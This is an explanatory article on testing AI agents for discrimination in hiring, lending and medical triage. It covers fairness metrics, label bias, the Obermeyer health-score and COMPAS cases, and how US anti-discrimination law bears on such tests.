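# Testing AI Agents for Discrimination When Their Training Data Reflects Unequal Histories

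## What is tested, and the terms the tests use

Tests for discrimination in AI agents check whether a system that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or prompt medical care treats some groups of people worse than others. An AI agent is a system that runs on a language model and takes decisions or actions, often over several steps, instead of only answering questions. A language model is software that learns from very large amounts of text how to produce more of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines agents more briefly as "systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight". These systems learn from text and records that people produced in societies where employers, banks and landlords long turned applicants away because of race, sex or disability, and a model can pick up that pattern.

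Estimates of how many decisions AI already shapes vary considerably by source. SHRM, the US association of human-resources (HR) professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the respondents, 39% worked in organisations that used AI in HR, and 27% reported its use in recruiting. Among employers with at least 5,000 staff, 60% used AI in HR. The report gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. SHRM did not weight the answers, so the percentages describe its panel better than they describe the country.

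Other polls have found much higher figures. MyPerfectResume, a company that sells help with résumés, polled 1,000 US human-resources employees in March 2026 for *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026), and 73% said they used AI in hiring decisions. In the same poll, 65% said that AI rejected applicants before any person had looked at them, according to WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026). Somebody who asks a chatbot to compare two candidates can truthfully say they use AI in hiring decisions, which probably explains much of the gap between 73% and SHRM's 27%. SHRM's figure is the safer estimate of how many organisations have made AI a regular part of recruiting.

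Landlords seem to use AI more than mortgage lenders do. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined mortgages in *Property Technology for Homebuying* (2025). Lenders rely heavily on the automated underwriting systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from them. But those systems do not use AI to decide whether a loan qualifies for purchase, and lenders do not widely use AI to make the credit decision either. By contrast, when researchers surveyed 400 landlords in California for TechEquity's *Screened out of housing* (2024), almost two-thirds had received tenant-screening reports with some AI-generated score or recommendation. An AI-generated score is very different from an AI agent, though, and the difference matters for testing.

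### An agent that screens 1,000 applications

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for a group of similar jobs and gives them to an agent, along with the job description and a page of instructions. The agent reads every application and writes to some applicants for more information, such as the dates of a job or proof of a licence. It then scores each application from 0 to 100 and books interviews with the highest-scoring applicants.

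Products of roughly this kind are on the market. Onrec's *AI agents are entering recruitment. Where should human judgement begin?* (2026) describes a recruiter who gives a tool a brief and gets back a shortlist. The same tool may then draft messages to candidates and help arrange the next step. Most applicants never get past screening. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) cites figures from Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, showing that only three applications in 100 reach an interview. Greenhouse advises employers who use AI interviews to have a recruiter review the scores before anyone advances or is rejected. The example omits this review so that any gap between groups comes from the agent alone.

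The language model inside the agent has been through two stages of training. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly after each attempt. The model learns grammar and facts this way, and it also picks up the tendency of certain names to appear near certain occupations. In post-training, the developer refines the model for particular tasks by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding outputs that people or other programs rate highly, and training it to follow instructions and operate tools such as a calendar. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, developers increasingly rely on this second stage for gains in capability. The employer in the example bought access to a finished model, without doing any of this training,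 and steers it with that page of instructions.

Associations from the first stage can survive the second. Bano and Zowghi (2026) ran two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, through a simulated recruitment exercise with 300 candidate profiles for four software-engineering roles. Both models favoured male profiles, especially for senior posts, which the researchers attribute to associations in language, images and employment records. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4, so the result is evidence that such associations can persist, but only limited evidence about the models employers now buy.

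Older hiring software works differently. As Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* describes it, this software takes data about a candidate and infers how well that person might perform in the job. The vendor starts with a table of past employees that has one row per person and columns such as years of experience, qualifications and test results. Another column holds the recorded outcome, which is the past result the model has to predict, such as a performance rating. A program searches for the weights that best reproduce that column from the others. Given a new applicant's row, the resulting model returns one number. Some tenant-screening tools work the same way. In GAO's *Rental Housing* (2025), the inputs include credit, criminal and eviction history, and the output is a score or a recommendation to the landlord.

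A scoring model of this sort is comparatively easy to examine because its inputs are known columns and the same row normally produces the same score. The agent has no fixed columns. It reads the cover letter, including any hobbies mentioned there, and if it sends a question to only one of two applicants, it then scores two files that contain different kinds of information. It may also give the same application a slightly different score the second time. A gap between groups can appear in any of the agent's actions, including who it sends questions to, how it scores applicants, and who it gives interview slots.

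For that reason, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) record more than a final answer in *AgentFairBench*, a set of tests for hiring, lending and medical triage. In the hiring test, the model must give a yes-or-no decision on whether to advance a candidate and a quality score from 0 to 100. Under one condition it may request one more piece of information, and the researchers log whether it does. If every version of an application passes the threshold, the yes-or-no decisions match even when one group's scores are five points lower, but someone will lose an interview because of that gap once places are limited. The researchers also expected that a model could write evenhandedly about groups and still act unevenly, but their measurements on four models did not support this in the form they had predicted. Their set-up is simpler than the running example because each decision is a single call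 to the model and nobody answers its request for information.

### What the law forbids

A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability. The list depends on the kind of decision. In the United States, according to GAO, the Fair Housing Act covers race, color, religion, sex, familial status, national origin and disability, while the Equal Credit Opportunity Act includes marital status for borrowers. The running example uses sex, with 600 male and 400 female applicants, only because two groups keep the arithmetic short. The agent can respond to an applicant's sex even if the application form doesn't ask about it, because first names usually reveal it and a gap for maternity leave may too.

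Three legal terms recur wherever people argue about such tests.

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, such as when an agent marks down an application because the applicant is a woman.

Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group more than another without sufficient justification. If the agent deducted points for any break in employment, and more women than men had taken a break to raise children, the deduction could have a disparate impact even though it applied to everyone.

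Equal protection is the US Constitution's guarantee that government will not discriminate intentionally. It would apply to a city that used the agent to hire people, but not to a private company, which must follow statutes instead.

### Three comparisons

Nearly all the tests compare one of three things: selection rates across groups, decisions on cases that differ only in a signal of group membership, or errors across groups. Invented figures for the 1,000 applications illustrate what each comparison can detect. "Suited" here means the person would have done the job well.

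| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 600 | 400 |
| Suited to the job | 120 | 80 |
| Suited and interviewed | 60 | 28 |
| Unsuited and interviewed | 12 | 8 |
| All interviewed | 72 | 36 |

A group's **selection rate** is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision, here an interview. The rate is 12% for men (72 out of 600) and 9% for women (36 out of 400), which is three-quarters of the men's rate. Calculating it requires only each applicant's group and the decision, so this is the easiest of the comparisons to run on a system already in use. The comparison doesn't show what caused the gap. The agent may have reacted to women's names, to career breaks, or to a qualification that the job requires and fewer of the women had.

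**Cases that differ only in a group signal.** A tester can check whether an applicant's apparent sex affects the decision by submitting two copies of one application, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The copies are otherwise identical, so if the decisions differ, the cause is either the name or the model's ordinary variation between runs. Morla and colleagues use sets of six copies, which cross three racial groups (White, Black and Hispanic) with two genders. They point out that a name also suggests social class and differs in how familiar it is, so the model responds to all of these signals and not to race alone.

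Tests of this kind need no real applicants and no knowledge of who would have done well, but they can miss a great deal. The agent that takes points off for career breaks passes, because both copies of an application contain the same break and lose the same points. Among real applicants, the deduction still lowers women's selection rate. Conversely, an agent that favoured women's names in some applications and men's names in others could select women and men at equal rates overall and still fail on the copies.

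The agent can make two kinds of **error**. A false positive is booking an interview with someone unsuited to the job, and a false negative is passing over someone suited to it. False negatives are a familiar problem in hiring. In a Greenhouse poll reported by Human Resources Director, 34% of respondents said they often screened out legitimate candidates because an application looked fake or AI-generated.

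The false positive rate is the share of unsuited applicants whom the agent selects. The agent selected 12 of the 480 unsuited men and 8 of the 320 unsuited women for interviews, or 2.5% of each group. The false negative rate is the share of suited applicants whom the agent rejects. It rejected 60 of the 120 suited men, or 50%, and 52 of the 80 suited women, or 65%. Someone who checked only false positives would have missed that suited women were less likely than suited men to get an interview.

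Comparing error rates can also give a different result from comparing selection rates. If only 40 of the 400 women in the table were suited to the job, an agent with the same error rates for women as for men would interview 20 of the 40 suited women and 9 of the 360 unsuited ones. That is 29 women, a selection rate of 7.25%. The error rates would be equal, but the gap in selection rates would be wider than before. Arithmetic cannot settle whether this agent or the original one is fairer, and the choice of comparison often determines the verdict before anyone runs a test.

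Comparing errors is also difficult in practice, because no employer has the data for one row of the table. Nobody knows how many of the 892 people without an interview would have done the job well. Testers therefore use recorded outcomes, such as the performance ratings of people the employer hired earlier. If supervisors underrated women in those records, a fault researchers call label bias, some suited women are recorded as unsuited, and the test counts the agent's rejection of women like them as correct.

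## How biased records train an agent and mislead its tests

Past inequality can reach an AI agent's decisions by four routes. First, supervisors, doctors and courts made more mistakes about one group than another when they recorded outcomes, and a model trained on their records learned to predict what they wrote. Second, the records don't show how the people they turned away would have done. Third, the records contain proxies, which are neutral-looking features, such as a postcode, that carry information about a protected characteristic. Deleting the column for race or sex therefore leaves much of that information in place. Fourth, a language model learns links between groups and occupations from its pretraining text, although post-training may change them.

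Label bias harms both training and testing, because developers train models on the faulty records and testers check the models against records with the same faults.

### A health score that predicted spending

The clearest example is a scoring tool from American healthcare that is older and much simpler than today's agents. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

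The tool predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims data, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs, but not race. The hospital treated that prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. The tool automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and prompted the patient's own doctor to consider enrolment for those above the 55th.

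Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores and later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The tool looked fair when they compared its scores with costs. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. But a comparison with illness showed a large disparity, with Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores having 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8.

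The hospital's records showed that Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers point to obstacles that come with poverty, such as transport and childcare, and to discrimination and mistrust between Black patients and the health system. A model that predicted costs accurately would therefore understate how ill Black patients were. The researchers then simulated a correction, replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the threshold were equally ill in both groups. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

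They also trained three new models that differed only in the outcome to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The models differed only modestly in accuracy. The largest difference they found was in the share of all costs that came from the patients each model ranked highest, which was 16.5% for the total-cost model and 12.1% for the chronic-conditions model. Review by doctors did little to correct the original tool's bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% that a random draw within each band of scores would have produced.

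The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a new outcome that combined health with cost. By their measure, Black patients originally had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new outcome cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, extended this finding using the data that Obermeyer's team had released, whose values are synthetic to protect patients. They trained two models to predict the same flawed outcome, future cost. One used all 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. The extra inputs improved predictions of spending but made the larger model worse at identifying need. At every programme size they tried,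 the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the tool despite the problem, because cost is reliable and well measured. Hiring algorithms have the same weakness. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these algorithms predict past employment decisions or supervisors' ratings, and that race and gender biases affect both.

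### How much of the bias a model copies

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) measured this copying in a setting close to recruitment. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, each with a résumé, transcripts, letters and essays. Admissions officers had scored every application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated those scores as the truth, then deliberately biased them by adding about *b* points to each man's score and subtracting about *b* from each woman's.

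Next they used an OpenAI model to turn the documents into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. They trained a simple statistical model to predict the corrupted scores from these numbers and withheld the applicants' gender. To see whether it had learned the bias anyway, they used language models to write a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns and similar cues, and compared the predicted scores. The average advantage of the male version follows a short formula:

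advantage = baseline + 2*b* × (shift in apparent gender)

The baseline is the gap that appears even with uncorrupted scores. It was −0.64, a small and imprecisely measured advantage for the female version. The shift in apparent gender is the change in the estimated probability that the applicant is a man when the cues change from female to male. It was 0.91, so almost all of the bias appeared in the gap. If *b* is 1, the formula gives −0.64 + 1.82, or an advantage of about 1.2 points for looking male. When *b* reached 2.5, the top fifth of applicants included almost no women. The admitted class also had lower uncorrupted scores, because weaker men took the places of stronger women.

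Employers who buy a finished agent could still expose it to their own past ratings, for instance by pasting successful past applications into its instructions as examples to follow or by letting it consult an older scoring tool.

### People without a recorded outcome

An employer finds out how well someone does a job only after hiring them. Similarly, a court that keeps a defendant in jail can't find out whether they would have reoffended on bail. A model trained on such records learns only from the outcomes of people who passed an earlier, possibly unfair, selection.

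The direction of the resulting error is hard to guess. Suppose managers used to hire women only if they were clearly better than the men. The women they hired would then have excellent ratings, and a model trained on those ratings might slightly favour women. If managers instead hired women only into posts with poor support, the women's ratings would be lower, and the model might favour men. In both cases, the ratings leave out the capable women who were not hired.

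Missing outcomes make the false negative rate especially hard to measure. If the employer follows the agent's advice, suitable applicants whom the agent rejects never get the job, so they never receive a rating. The tester then has to rely on ratings of people hired by another method or at another time.

Sometimes a whole group is missing from the records. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) followed seven stages of hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that searches for and shortlists candidates through an outside company's platform. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the auditors found none in the pipeline. Comparing the platform's errors across age groups could not have exposed this, because the platform made no decisions about older candidates.

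### Proxies and associations in text

Some systems use sensitive information openly. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) describes an algorithm that the Dutch tax authorities introduced in 2013 to detect fraud in childcare benefits. It used nationality as a risk factor, and the authorities went on to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of families. Deman notes that most AI systems do not take protected characteristics as inputs and instead rely on neutral data that correlate with them. The American health tool worked this way.

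Removing every trace of a characteristic from a text is very difficult. Isley and colleagues trained a model to predict applicants' gender from the embeddings and measured its success by AUC, the probability that it correctly tells which is which when given one man's and one woman's application. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. The model scored 99.6% on the original applications and still scored 81.3% after the researchers replaced names, pronouns and other obvious cues with neutral wording. The remaining clues were presumably many weak signals, such as choice of words, activities and subjects studied.

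A proxy can do harm even when the recorded outcomes are right. An internal hiring algorithm at Amazon marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in a mention of captaining a women's chess club. The usual explanation is that Amazon's hiring records were biased. Isley and colleagues suggest that the model may instead have lacked some job-relevant information that differs on average between men and women, and used signs of gender as a stand-in for it. Similarly, in their own experiment, the text-based model gave female versions that small advantage with uncorrupted scores, and the advantage nearly disappeared when they supplied a broader set of facts about each applicant. The two explanations would require different fixes at Amazon, and the public facts aren't enough to tell which is correct.

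Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain a subtler way that a postcode can mislead. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where police patrol heavily. If neighbourhood has little effect on how people behave, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer there to build up the same record, but is still more likely to be arrested again. A model that predicts arrests will therefore use the postcode to raise that person's risk score, even though they are less likely to commit a new offence.

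Pretraining text has no column of outcomes to correct. The preference for male profiles that Bano and Zowghi observed may have come from thousands of ordinary, true sentences about engineers and managers. The old pattern also may not survive post-training. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found that the gap between White-sounding and Black-sounding names reversed direction between model generations. Testers therefore have to measure which group a current agent favours rather than infer it from history.

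### Two ways to compare errors

**Equalized odds** requires groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Women and men who are suited to the job must have the same chance of selection, and the same must hold for women and men who are unsuited to it. Some researchers call this error rate balance.

**Predictive parity** requires that the share of selected people who were suited, called the positive predictive value (PPV), be equal across groups. In the example of 1,000 applications, 60 of the 72 men invited to interview were suited, a PPV of 83%, as were 28 of the 36 women, a PPV of 78%. Calibration, a related test for scores, requires that people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. The health tool's scores were calibrated for costs but not for illness.

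An agent can pass a test that compares error rates across groups and still be bad at choosing applicants. For example, one that gave interviews to a random 10% of applicants would satisfy equalized odds. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) raises the same concern about AI résumé screeners, which may appear unbiased only because they cannot evaluate candidates.

Official guidance uses both tests. The Commonwealth of Virginia's *AI Bias and Fairness Guidebook*, written for state agencies, gives example limits of five percentage points for the difference between groups in either error rate. It also warns agencies that they typically cannot satisfy all definitions of fairness at once. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with one equation:

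FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that is suited. The equation follows from counting. In a group of 100 people, 100*p* are suited, and the agent selects 100*p* × (1 − FNR) of them. For every suited person it selects, it also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuited ones. The product of these two numbers is the number of false positives, and dividing it by the number of unsuited people, 100(1 − *p*), gives FPR.

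If two groups of 100 people have base rates of 50% and 30%, an agent with a PPV of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 for both groups will have different false positive rates. In the first group, it selects 40 of the 50 suited people and 10 of the 50 unsuited ones, a false positive rate of 20%. In the second, it selects 24 of the 30 suited people and 6 of the 70 unsuited ones, a rate of 8.6%. The difference of 11.4 points is more than twice Virginia's example limit. Closing it would make either the PPVs or the false negative rates unequal. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the agent never selects anyone unsuited.

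Whether the 8.6% matters depends on what happens to the people selected. In criminal justice, a false positive can mean jail. In hiring, it means an unsuited applicant gets an interview, which might not trouble many people as long as suited applicants have equal chances.

### The dispute over COMPAS

This conflict arose in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Using records from Broward County, Florida, ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the tool was well calibrated.

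Both sides' numbers were correct. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants had a recorded reoffence within two years. Given those base rates, a tool with predictive parity must have unequal error rates. Because of this imbalance, if courts punish defendants rated high-risk more severely, Black defendants who will not reoffend receive harsher treatment on average than White defendants who will not. To equalise the false positive rates while keeping predictive parity, the tool would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who did reoffend.

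The base rates came from arrests, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova herself warned about this, citing FBI figures in which police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Relying on arrests weakens the case for a popular reading of the mathematics, which treated unequal error rates as a harmless by-product of unequal base rates.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) took up the warning in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. They supposed that White defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants but that police caught fewer of them. Under most assumptions about which White defendants had escaped arrest, the gaps between the groups were larger than in ProPublica's data. The defence of COMPAS was also fragile, because the tool would have failed a standard test of calibration if only 20 White defendants in a single band of scores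 had reoffended without arrest. So both ProPublica's findings and the replies to them show how COMPAS performs on arrests, and cannot show how it performs on actual crime.

### How a test can prefer the worse model

The same problem arises in hiring. Suppose an employer has two groups of 100 employees, A and B, and 50 people in each are truly qualified for promotion. Supervisors judged everyone in group A correctly. In group B, they recorded only 30 people as good and underrated the other 20 who were qualified. The tester's job is easier in this example because everyone has a recorded outcome.

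Now compare two models. The copying model reproduces the records exactly and selects 50 people from A and 30 from B. The accurate model selects the 50 qualified people in each group. Neither makes any errors in group A, whichever standard the tester uses. In group B, the results depend on the standard:

| Group B | Measured against the records | Measured against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Copying model, false positive rate | 0% | 0% |
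| Copying model, false negative rate | 0% | 40% |
| Accurate model, false positive rate | 28.6% | 0% |
| Accurate model, false negative rate | 0% | 0% |

The copying model matches the records perfectly and passes both equalized odds and predictive parity, yet it finds only 30 of the 50 qualified people in group B (60%). The accurate model selects 20 of the 70 people in group B whom supervisors had recorded as poor, and these count as false positives, which gives the false positive rate of 28.6%. Its PPV is 60% in group B and 100% in group A, so it fails predictive parity as well.

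An employer who insisted that the accurate model pass equalized odds could meet the test by making worse decisions. The employer could reject the 20 underrated people again, or select about 14 unqualified people from group A so that the false positive rates roughly matched.

Studies of simulated and real data agree with the arithmetic. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) points out that when errors in the records are more common in one group, even the best possible classifier fails equalized odds, so a method that enforces equalized odds could not recover that classifier. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) reports that enforcing equality without allowing for such errors can increase inequality in outcomes. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023), researchers flipped some recorded outcomes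 at random. The measured gaps between groups changed both when the errors were in the training data and when they were in the test data, although random flips may harm a model more than real mistakes do.

Comparing selection rates would have exposed the copying model, which selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B. The ratio is 0.6, well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. The accurate model selects half of each group. But this comparison gives the right answer only because the groups are equally qualified. If the supervisors had been right and group B had only 30 qualified members, the records would be identical, but the copying model would make no errors, and the model that selected 50 people from group B would be promoting 20 who were unqualified. The tester cannot distinguish these two situations from the records alone and needs information from another source.

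### Partial remedies

**A better outcome measure.** The most direct remedy is to measure the outcome that matters, as the maker of the health tool began to do. Where that is too expensive, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest obtaining the true outcome for a smaller subset of people and using it to check the model. An employer might give a work test to a random sample of past applicants, including some it rejected. If two groups with very unequal ratings did equally well on the test, the employer would have good reason to distrust the ratings. However, the work test could itself be biased, and rejected applicants may not turn up for it.

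Isley and colleagues kept the corrupted scores but restricted the model's inputs. With admissions staff, they drew up 396 measures that mattered for admission, such as past coursework and work experience, and had language models score each application on them. These measures predicted gender poorly, with an AUC of 61.7%. A model trained on them scored male and female versions of an application almost the same, however much bias the researchers had added to the training scores. As in the worked example, testing against the corrupted scores was misleading. The models that used the full text looked more accurate on that test, even though the restricted model was the most accurate when measured against the original scores.

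The restricted model could still learn a bias that worked through a legitimate measure. In one version, the corrupted scores favoured people who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. Changing the apparent gender of an application still made no difference, so the model passed that test. But because field of study was one of the measures, the quality of the admitted class fell as the bias grew. The evidence comes from a single master's programme, and the approach depends on experts who can say what they are looking for.

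Researchers can measure discrimination in human decisions by sending employers matched applications that differ only in one trait, such as the applicant's age. Because the researchers control the qualifications, an unexplained difference in replies is evidence that the recorded outcomes are themselves biased. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) used data from a large study of this kind on age discrimination in hiring. They tested a common repair, which resamples the training data until both groups have the same base rate. The resulting models sometimes appeared fair by the usual measures but had an absolute disparity of about 10% when measured properly. They propose instead estimating how likely it is that discrimination affected each record's outcome, and correcting the data accordingly.

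Such a study covers only the decisions it sampled, typically whether an employer replied to an application. It cannot show whether supervisors later rated people fairly, because the applicants are fictitious. A correction may also fail to work on new data. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found that a threshold for flagging biased decisions, tuned on one dataset, worked poorly on another. It recommends resetting the threshold for each employer, which requires a new sample of decisions that somebody has already checked.

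**Bounds on the error.** A tester who cannot correct the records can still work out how much a given number of mistakes would change the result. Fogliato and colleagues derived limits for the case in which the records miss some positive outcomes but never invent any. Let *h* be the number of qualified people whom supervisors underrated. Among those recorded as poor, of whom there are *N*, let *F* be the number the model selected. Then

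(*F* − *h*)/(*N* − *h*) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ *F*/(*N* − *h*)

For the accurate model in group B, *F* is 20 and *N* is 70. If the tester suspects that supervisors underrated 20 people but doesn't know which ones, the actual false positive rate could range from 0%, if the model selected all 20, to 40%, if it rejected them all. The false negative rate has the same range. If supervisors underrated only 5 people, the false positive rate would be between 23.1% and 30.8%.

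The copying model's false negative rate is less uncertain. The model rejected everyone in group B whom supervisors had recorded as poor, so it missed every qualified person among them. If supervisors underrated 20 people, the rate is exactly 40%.

These limits are valid but often too wide to decide anything. For COMPAS, Fogliato and colleagues supposed that hidden reoffenders made up 12% of White defendants. The tool's AUC for that group could then be as low as 0.51, barely better than guessing, or as high as 0.84. The tester also has to propose a plausible number of mistakes without being able to get it from the records. But the limits are very informative when a small number of mistakes would be enough to reverse a finding. In sentencing data from Pennsylvania, the researchers' own risk score was clearly miscalibrated between Black and White offenders. The whole discrepancy could have arisen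 if 6.9% of the White offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest.

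## What anti-discrimination law and equal protection require a test to show

The same gap between groups can be strong evidence under one legal rule and very weak evidence under another. In the running example, the agent interviews 12% of the men and 9% of the women. A woman it rejected could use those figures in a disparate impact claim without proving that the employer meant to discriminate. If the employer were a city and she sued under the Constitution instead, she would have to prove that intent, which is the hardest part of such a case, and the figures alone would not prove it.

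Most US claims about hiring rest on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both public and private employers, so an applicant rejected by a city can bring a statutory claim and a constitutional claim together.

### Disparate impact

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, reserved its better jobs for people with a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. But census figures showed that 34% of White men and 12% of Black men in the state had finished high school, and neither requirement had much to do with job performance. The Court ruled unanimously for the Black employees (Teaching American History,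 *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*). The central passage of its opinion extends Title VII to practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" (quoted in Hart 2011, *From Wards Cove to Ricci*).

*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) made these claims harder to win. At a salmon cannery in Alaska, most cannery workers were nonwhite and most people in the other jobs were White, and a court of appeals found a disparate impact from that contrast alone. The Supreme Court held that the workers should have compared the people in those other jobs with the qualified people in the labour market, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse explains, and that they had to identify the specific practice behind the gap. It also ruled that an employer only had to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the worker then had to persuade the court. Education Week (1989) reported that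 Justice White, who wrote the opinion, admitted that earlier rulings could be read as putting the burden of persuasion on the employer.

Congress moved the burden back to employers in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, but kept the requirement to identify a specific practice. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that calls the government's past use of these rules unconstitutional, sets out the three steps that now apply:

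1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact.

**The practice and the gap.** Comparing selection rates is the natural test for the first step, but the tester has to compare the right people. Suppose the job requires a licence, which 400 of the 600 men and 200 of the 400 women hold, and the agent interviews only licence-holders, 72 men and 36 women. It then selects 12% of all the men and 9% of all the women, but 18% of the licence-holders of each sex. The licence requirement caused the gap, not the agent's scoring, so the applicant would have to challenge that requirement and the employer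 would have to justify it.

Identifying the practice is much harder when the agent weighs everything in an application at once. Goodman, in *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability*, contrasts a height and weight requirement for prison guards, whose effect on women is easy to see, with machine-learning systems that screen people on an unknown basis. An exception in the 1991 Act may help, since the court may treat the whole decision process as one practice if the applicant shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. An agent that reads an application and returns one score seems to fit this exception well. If the agent also sends questions and books interviews, its logs may let a tester measure each action separately. Under *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), balanced final totals do not excuse a discriminatory step in the process.

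A tester who suspects one factor can check it by removing it from the real applications and running them again. If removing career breaks raises the women's selection rate from 9% to 10.5%, the agent's treatment of breaks explains much of the gap. This resembles a paired test, except that the tester changes a neutral feature instead of the name.

**Business necessity.** For the second step, the employer needs evidence that the agent's scores are related to job performance. Employers usually compare the scores with recorded outcomes, so label bias in those outcomes can help their defence. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, Title VII does not define "job related" or "business necessity", which leaves room to argue over how strong the evidence must be.

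Software makes the third step, showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists, easier. An applicant who sued over an aptitude test had to find another test and estimate how people would have done on it. With an agent, an expert can change the instructions and rerun the same 1,000 applications. Suppose that without the deduction for career breaks, the agent interviews 66 men and 42 women, and 88 of these 108 people are suited to the job. The original agent also interviewed 108 people, 88 of them suited. The selection rates would now be 11% for men and 10.5% for women, and the employer would struggle to explain why it needed the deduction. In practice, the applicant would first have to get access to the agent, and somebody would have to work out who was suited.

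The Fair Housing Act also allows disparate impact claims, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money, including many hospitals, prohibits only intentional discrimination. Under Title VII, a court can order back pay and a change of practice for disparate impact, but it can award compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination.

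### Disparate treatment

To win a disparate treatment claim, an applicant has to prove three things:

1. The employer treated the applicant worse than it would have treated somebody else in a similar position.
2. A protected characteristic was a cause of the difference.
3. The difference in treatment was intentional.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) explains what counts as a cause. Three employers had dismissed workers for being gay or transgender, and the Court held that this was discrimination because of sex. Under the Court's test, one alters a single fact, leaves everything else alone, and asks whether the employer would still have made the same decision. A fact that makes the difference is a but-for cause. A decision can have many such causes, so an employer cannot escape liability by pointing to another.

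A paired test follows almost the same procedure, provided that the model, its instructions and the rival applicants also stay the same. No court could rerun a human recruiter's decision this way, because the recruiter might remember the first copy of the application. *Bostock* and the older cases it relies on also affect how to design the test in practice.

Treating men and women equally as groups is no defence. In the Court's example, an employer who dismisses Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine breaks the law twice. Similarly, an agent might reject ten women it would have interviewed had they been men, and ten men it would have interviewed had they been women. The average difference between the male and female versions of the applications would be zero, despite up to 20 violations. A tester should therefore report both the average difference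 and the flip rate, which is the share of applications whose outcome changes when only the applicant's sex is changed. The tester should also account for how often the agent's decision changes when it receives the identical application twice.

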